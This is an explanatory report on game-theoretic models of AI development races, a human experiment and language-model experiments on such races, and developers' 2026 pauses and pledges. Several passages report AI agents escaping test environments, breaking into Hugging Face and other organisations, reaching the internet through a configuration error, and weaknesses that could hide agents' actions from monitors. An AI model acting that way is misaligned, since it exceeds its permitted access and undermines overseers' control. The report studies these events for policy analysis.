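As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms first release too early, then too many of them wait for a rival to go first, and finally neither wants to release. At intermediate levels of risk, a firm may release only because it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A believable promise by both firms to wait would be enough to stop it.

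Waiting too long lowers the firms' joint profits but does not necessarily harm the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is often best for neither firm to release early. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That is realistic for a faulty chatbot, but a firm cannot benefit from learning from a rival's mistake if the mistake destroys both companies.

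Making companies pay for all the harm they cause could also make them too cautious, because they don't receive all the benefits. If customers gain twice as much from a product as the company earns, the company's incentives match society's when it pays for a third of the harm. Partial liability of this kind corrects only the decision that the companies would make together. It doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation.

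In this model, developers with poor tests should be more inclined to wait. OpenAI released Astra after inconclusive tests, so it may have thought that the danger was small or that being first was valuable.

### How the distance to the prize changes the game

Companies also learn from each other's success. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) represents this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread when others see them succeed. In the model, teams move towards a final prize, and those that ignore precautions move *s* times as fast as safe ones. The more often a team ignores precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a disaster and lose everything.

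When the prize is near, it matters much more than what the teams earn on the way. A team that always ignores precautions has a disaster with probability *p*. Two such teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Two safe teams therefore do better if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk is higher. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of one-half. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, for a total of one and a half, which is then multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Safety therefore has the advantage only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

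If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the teams as a group | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle row shows a conflict between what each team does and what all the teams would prefer. In the simulation, about 81 per cent of teams are unsafe when the risk is 75 per cent, but almost none are when it is 90 per cent. In the top row, a safety rule could leave the teams worse off, though the model doesn't count harm to anyone else.

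Reciprocity could encourage safety. A reciprocating team is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This doesn't help when the prize is near, because the unsafe team gains a decisive lead before the other can respond. Han and colleagues conclude that outside rewards or penalties are necessary.

When the prize is very far away, the same strategy can sustain safety. A reciprocating team loses little in one bad round and avoids falling behind in later ones. In two simulations with a million steps to the prize and a 75 per cent risk of disaster, only 13 and 20 per cent of teams were unsafe. Reciprocity is particularly useful when outsiders can't easily detect unsafe work, but when they can, teams do better by always being safe.

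Whether AI developers can rely on reciprocity therefore depends partly on how close they think AGI is. Exaggerated claims that AGI is close could also start a race by convincing developers that they are already in one and making them less careful.

### Where the models agree and disagree

In all these models, competing firms can end up worse off by their own standards than they would under an agreement, even if they care about safety. This supports the safety half of the claim, but only for some levels of danger and some sizes of prize. None of the models tests the other half, that competition favours AI that replaces labour.

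They disagree about whether adding rivals makes the problem worse.

| Model | What firms choose | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions | Usually more dangerous |
| Polborn | Restrictions on the product | Safer if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Spending on speed or safety | More dangerous |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Compute for capability research | More dangerous in the cases Gan tested |
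| Choi and colleagues | When to release | Not studied, since there are always two firms |
| Han and colleagues | Whether to follow precautions | Unsafe behaviour spreads at higher levels of risk when the prize is near |

The models also differ on whether greater danger makes firms more careful. In Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND, a high enough cost of catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model of two firms deciding how fast to advance, high risk also rules out endless racing. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms can keep racing however large the shared catastrophe is.

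The difference comes mainly from what a firm expects to happen if it stops. Greater danger gives a firm a good reason to hold back if its own work adds most of the danger or if its rivals would stop too, but a weak reason if a rival would continue regardless.

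## What experiments and the developers' record show

The models of competition rest on assumptions about how developers respond to danger and to their rivals. Two experiments reported in 2026 tested how people and language models respond in a simplified race. The developers' conduct that year is a less controlled test, but it involves real companies and real money.

### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 340 completed the study. Each player acted as a company competing against one other player. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, then saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

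The game had five rules:

1. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it by 1.5 steps.
2. Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
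4. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players won 50 each.
5. A player who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum. The loser did not face this risk.

The maximum chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

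Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to be related to their choices in the race. Neither prediction came true. After the first round, players in both groups were unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and the gambling task did not predict who would be unsafe.

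The size of the prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A player who is also always safe gets 9 points and half the prize, or 59 points in total. A player who is unsafe just once wins the whole prize and gets 110.4 points, unless the risk leads to losing them all. In the group with the 90 per cent maximum, the chance of that is one-ninth of 90 per cent, or 10 per cent, so the player expects about 99 points. In the group with the 60 per cent maximum, the player expects about 103. Both figures are well above the 59 points from always being safe.

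Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum of 10 per cent. Its players were unsafe 64 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the others. (One chart caption in the paper reverses the direction.) The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players in the new group and only 24 of the 105 in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and the influence of paired players on each other.

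### Whether falling behind makes players less safe

After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are more tentative than successful predictions, because a researcher who looks for enough of them will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If the rival had just acted unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

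The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, players with a larger lead made slightly more unsafe choices. The experiment offers only limited support for the idea that companies cut back on safety because they are falling behind.

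It also cannot show how much unsafe behaviour competition causes, because every player had a rival and could win the same prize. There was no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, which leaves out the hazard externality, a major reason for going too fast in several of the models.

### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Copies of each model played against each other, and the researchers compared 60 records of play per model with the human results. The table shows how often each model was unsafe in the first five rounds.

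| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

The averages do not show how differently the models played. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. People hardly changed their play between the two higher levels of risk, and individuals differed much more from one another. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns. The human players showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

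The researchers told some models in the prompt that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from most cautious to boldest. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such an instruction is not comparable to a person's own attitude to risk, which had almost no relation to how people played in the human experiment.

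Some of the models also played races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Adding rivals therefore did not steadily increase unsafe play. This is a poor test of the theoretical models, though, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed with the number of players.

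Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With the two boldest descriptions, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe choices put a company in the lead, so most leaders had already taken risks. Real developers may also be ahead because they took risks earlier, so comparing leaders with followers doesn't directly show how being ahead affects a company's behaviour.

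It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed by up to 34 percentage points when they put the same rules in a different story. This detailed test covered only Qwen, so the other models may have understood the game better.

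### From players to companies

People in the human experiment accepted a serious risk of losing their earnings, and a general taste for risk did not explain it. It is therefore plausible that cautious leaders of AI companies would also take risks in a race, but we can't infer from the experiment how often they do so or how much safety work they cut.

The players knew the exact chance of a setback, while developers disagree widely about the danger. Players could not negotiate, and their total bonus was at most £5. Companies make decisions through executives, boards and lawyers, and they have to consider regulators, customers and staff who might resign. Companies can also harm people who have no part in the race.

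The language-model results are even further from company behaviour. Claude was cautious in a game and Gemini took risks, but this is not evidence that Anthropic is cautious or Google reckless. The results matter more for deciding whether to let such models advise companies or act for them.

### Weaker promises

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Four companies, including Anthropic, weakened such pledges, and some cited competitors.

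A report summarised by Fudan University gives the reasoning behind this kind of change. A laboratory that pauses while others continue falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore favours a joint pause by laboratories in several countries, with a way to check that each has stopped. In June, Anthropic similarly called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, but said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down.

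A company in an assurance game would make this offer, because it wants to hold back only if others do. But a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer, knowing that some rival would probably refuse. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says he does not consider the offer genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

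Competition is still the most likely reason for the weaker pledges. Anthropic, at least, probably didn't weaken its pledges because it had come to think AI was less dangerous, since its warnings have grown stronger. The old promises may also have been too vague or too difficult to apply. The companies' own explanations are not conclusive, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting to a badly written promise or a wish for more revenue.

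The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a risky system is weaker evidence that competition reduces safety effort. It shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but its safety effort falls only if it uses the clause. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as part of a broader tightening of standards. If the new version keeps the clause, OpenAI could still loosen its requirements after a rival's release.

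There is less evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. Robinson's complaint about the rush between OpenAI's launches is one insider's account, and the inconclusive tests of Astra could have taken as long as earlier ones. To measure a reduction, an outsider would need to know how many days and staff each developer devoted to testing successive models, and how many dangers it tested for. The number of dangers matters because a more capable model needs more tests.

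### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause applied to the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause, as Fortune (2026) reported.

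OpenAI may have paused the run partly to fix a security failure and partly because it had come to see its models as more dangerous. The company said that it was not simply reacting to the attack. By then it also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

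A company short of compute might also welcome a break in training, because it could use the chips for something else. OpenAI did move much of the compute it took from Astra-class models to other models. The pause may have been partly a convenient way to free up chips, or OpenAI may have paused for safety and not wanted to leave expensive machines idle. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to tell which explanation is right.

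Competition does not easily explain the pause, since its obvious effect would have been to keep OpenAI training. It may instead have affected how much work OpenAI paused. The company stopped the work it considered most dangerous and continued the rest, which limited how far it could fall behind.

### Anthropic's first pause

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. It then stopped cyber evaluations by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

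Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted predictable, industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He thought the companies still needed to use the extra time to build serious controls.

Both companies' pauses fit Adler's description. Each company decided what to stop and when it had done enough, and neither committed to stopping after the next incident.

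### The September pause and the cancelled release

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

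OpenAI used part of the pause to test its defences by having teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Outside evaluators could not fully confirm this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had found several other weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

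The quick restart is not strong evidence of competitive pressure. A company under pressure from rivals might well restart before outsiders had checked its work, but companies also routinely rely on their own engineers to decide when a repair is finished.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This was a greater sacrifice than a short pause in training, because OpenAI gave up a new product just after Anthropic had released one.

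Even so, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Business customers are unlikely to want an agent that does things they have not authorised, and OpenAI might have to pay for any damage it caused. The decision also counts against a simple version of the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind, since OpenAI held the model back even though Altman has admitted that the company had fallen behind in research.

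### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents".

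Anthropic reports that it has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. It also now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it may have been partly publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pre-training starts. Anthropic had disclosed the delay more than a month earlier, in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares. It said it had postponed pre-training "for more than a month" to protect its weights, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

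That earlier disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. It does suggest that publicity influenced the timing and tone of the November announcement. Protecting the weights also has a commercial benefit, since a thief could copy a model that was expensive to develop. A developer might therefore have delayed training whether it cared about safety or only about its property.

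thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a mixed view of Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The company said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

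Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks. Amodei called it very substantial, since only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about 12. But even if it lost all six weeks, keeping up the new speed for the other 46 would give it nearly 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old speed. It will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, because smaller experiments are continuing.

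Neither company stopped selling its products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. It released two more models on 9 November, when its own delay had probably begun. Anthropic must have prepared the September release well before OpenAI's pause, so the timing doesn't show that it took advantage of the pause. The delays mainly affected future models, so any commercial cost would appear months later.

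Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding them to its global indexes. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for it.

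### Before or after an incident

Developers who slow down only after something goes wrong are relying on the first serious failure being recoverable. The table shows whether each known case of restraint came before or after an incident.

| Decision | Timing | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays the first version of Claude | No incident reported | About six months |
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, 2026 | Began months before the July incidents | February to June |
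| OpenAI pauses some training, August | After the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August | After Claude broke into three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | After a model got access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | After the summer's incidents, but before release | No new date announced at the time |
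| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | After the summer's incidents, but not in response to a new one | At least six weeks |

All the pauses in August and September followed incidents at the company that paused, so security failures explain the pauses better than a general change in attitude toward racing. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies during tests. The attacks by Google's models took place in May, but Google did not disclose them until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

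The two longest cases of restraint were both at Anthropic and came before the summer's incidents. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Both accounts are his own, and a chief executive has good reason to attribute a product's delay to caution. If they are accurate, a developer can give up several months without waiting for an accident.

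Competition for staff may make this easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competing for researchers raises standards in some areas even while competing for customers lowers them in others. But a rival can copy a popular safety practice to attract staff without slowing down, so this pressure is more likely to produce better testing than longer delays.

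## When rivals can hold back without a binding rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, although no law required it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together and stay slow. The answer depends on how dangerous racing is, how fast safety work advances, and how soon each firm can see what the other is doing.

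### When pacing is worth more than racing

In this model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and their capability is the sum of their past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause, the danger remains until the threshold catches up with the more capable firm.

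A firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of *β* for each unit of its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if both advance equally. Suppose that the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that they discount future profits at a rate of *r* a year. They can then compare two futures:

1. If both advance at speed *g*, they stay at the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow by *g*(*α* − *β*) a year, so each firm is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] times its current yearly profit.
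2. If both race, their profits grow by *α* − *β* a year, but they face a yearly hazard, *λ*. Each firm is worth 1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*] times its current yearly profit.
3. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing if *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right side of the last line is the extra growth the firms get by racing. The danger usually increases during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing hazard does.

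Suppose that *g* is 0.4 and *α* − *β* is 0.05. Profits then grow by 5 per cent a year if both firms race and by 2 per cent if both pace, so the effective hazard has to be at least 3 per cent a year for pacing to be worth as much as racing. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace. If both race, each is worth 11.1 times that profit at a hazard of 2 per cent and 9.1 times at a hazard of 4 per cent.

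A hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to about an 18 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Both firms would still prefer to race, because they count only their own lost profits. Better coordination between them would not help the public in this case. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

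When the hazard is above 3 per cent, both firms do better under joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If the firms are level and one is certain to race, the other loses profit by slowing down without reducing the danger, because its rival still passes the threshold. Each firm may therefore race because it expects the other to.

Even a leader may be unwilling to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing. The leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. Two level firms that paced permanently would each get 0.4 on the same assumptions.

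A leader does better by slowing down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*. This second limit is higher than the first because the rival keeps advancing, so the leader gives up all the growth that its own extra progress would have brought. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.05, the second limit is 6 per cent a year. The two limits divide the possible hazard levels into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
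|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 3% | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 3% to 6% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 6% | Pacing only |

In the middle region, as in the assurance game, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The region's width is (1 − *g*)*β*, so expectations matter over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

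Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If *g* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, they fall to 1.5 and 3 per cent, and a hazard of 4 per cent moves from the middle region to the one where only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which favours racing, but in this model the loss of racing's growth advantage has a larger effect. A more dangerous race also favours pacing, as does greater patience if the danger increases over time. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

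Firms can still be unsafe under "pacing only". If they start too far above the threshold, they keep racing because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up. Nobody knows where the threshold is for today's AI, but the break-ins during the summer of 2026 suggest that some models had already become too capable for their developers' controls.

Firms can also sustain pacing through the threat that both will race permanently if either stops pacing. When the hazard never exceeds the second limit, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But the most profitable arrangement for the firms is not always the safest. If a firm's own progress raises its profits quickly enough, the two can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

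These results are more hopeful than Gan's finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves little and doesn't last. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and both know where the threshold is. With a third firm that is certain to race, the other two would have much less reason to slow down. The model also treats the pace of safety progress as fixed, whereas real developers can speed it up by moving staff and compute into safety work.

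### How hidden models make restraint harder

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, *L*, between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond. With a six-month delay and a *g* of 0.4, that lead equals 3.6 months of full-speed progress. The firm keeps the lead even if its rival then races too.

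The delay matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the numbers in the earlier example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Effective hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 3.1% a year | 4 months |
| 3.5% a year | 21 months |
| 4% a year | Almost 4 years |

If the growth rates, the hazard and the discount rate were all ten times as high, these limits would be a tenth as long. The leading AI companies have been growing much faster than the firms in the example, so a delay of a few months could matter a lot. Above the second limit, pacing can survive any delay, though joint racing is also possible.

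Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal research. A company could also publish measurements of its unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's weekly blog post *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time in November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI suggested that it could help developers pace frontier development. It would help only if rivals also published their figures and could trust each other's.

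The model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Secrecy can therefore hide danger as well as a competitive advantage. Holding back a release for safety reasons also keeps the system hidden for longer, unless the developer discloses what it can do.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate:

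1. **High trust.** Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
2. **Shared upside.** Every company gains a lot if they all cooperate.
3. **Low exposure.** A company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't.
4. **Low advantage.** A company gains little by defecting while its rivals cooperate.
5. **Shared downside.** Every company does badly if they all defect.

The last four conditions affect how sure a company must be that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful too. In the assurance game described earlier, it had to be more than two-thirds sure. Adding one point to either payoff for being careful, or taking one point off either payoff for being fast, lowers that threshold to one-half.

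Trust between the present developers is fragile. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators, then agreed to weaker terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, in The Information, reports a more direct attempt to build trust. The deal reached the contracts stage before the companies dropped it, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Askell and colleagues warned that trust moves in cycles, because a company has reason to trust its rival less when the rival's trust in it falls. They also thought companies could begin to cooperate more easily if they knew they shared a concern. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July in favour of tools for pacing AI, which is good evidence that staff share a concern but weaker evidence of what their employers will do.

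Developers could benefit greatly from holding back together, since all of them would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The benefit is smaller if only some of them slow down, because the others can still cause a catastrophe. It also depends on what they agree to do. thezvi quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei does support a slower pace, so he evidently values slowing down together more than stopping completely.

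A developer probably loses little from a short delay, since Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling their products during theirs. It would lose much more from a longer one, because the two companies' models are so close in capability. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and was three points behind it on another index.

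When competition is close, a company also gains more by defecting, since it could take the lead within weeks by speeding up while its rival waits. Askell and colleagues expected this to reduce trust, because each company knows the others are tempted. But rivals can copy quickly, which limits how long the advantage lasts.

The last condition, a shared downside, is the hardest to judge because developers disagree about the danger. As in RAND's model, one developer that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. In the earlier example, a company that put the hazard at 2 per cent a year would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Better evidence about the danger could therefore encourage cooperation more than another promise would, if it persuades the less worried company.

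### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises help to a careful project that gets close to AGI first, which is meant to remove the reason to race in the final stage. The project would no longer have to cut safety to stay ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI would have less to lose by coming second. This is like reducing the enmity between two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where lower enmity lets the leader take more precautions.

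According to the charter on OpenAI's website, the typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. The charter does not say who would estimate that chance or decide whether the other project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".

The clause could fail even if OpenAI meant it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have distrusted each other's approach for years, so OpenAI could easily conclude that no rival qualifies. The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. When several companies are only months apart, they could all have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and each could believe it would succeed first.

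It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles* in April, but wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, yet the charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but his post does not explain why it omits the clause.

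To make the promise believable, OpenAI could name the companies that might qualify and let an independent panel decide when one of them had met the trigger. It could then sign contracts in advance specifying how much computing power and staff it would provide and what it would receive in return. The contracts would also have to bind future managers and investors, who would be giving up a chance at the industry's largest prize when they were close to winning it.

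### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. This protects it from holding back alone, so a company that wants to cooperate can make the promise at little risk. But a company that expects its rivals to refuse can also make the promise at little risk. Tech Trenches made this criticism of Anthropic's slowdown pledge in June, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

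A pledge that depends on rivals joining is less likely to take effect the more rivals it requires. If it requires four other companies, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41 per cent. Requiring only the two closest rivals would raise that chance to 64 per cent, but would leave the other two free to race.

Vague pledges can also leave every company waiting for another to move first. A more believable pledge would name the companies, the work each must stop and a starting date, and would take effect automatically once enough companies had signed. It would also need a way to check that they had stopped. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. A clear answer would show whether Amodei objects only to pausing unilaterally or to any pause.

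The threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model reverses the condition. Both companies hold back from the start, and each stops holding back if the other races. OpenAI has a similar rule, which allows it to relax its requirements after a rival's risky release. Such a pledge produces some restraint immediately, but it can collapse if a company misreads its rival's conduct. Askell and colleagues suggested some forgiveness, so that one error doesn't start a lasting cycle of distrust. For example, a company could give its rival a fixed period to explain or stop before speeding up itself.

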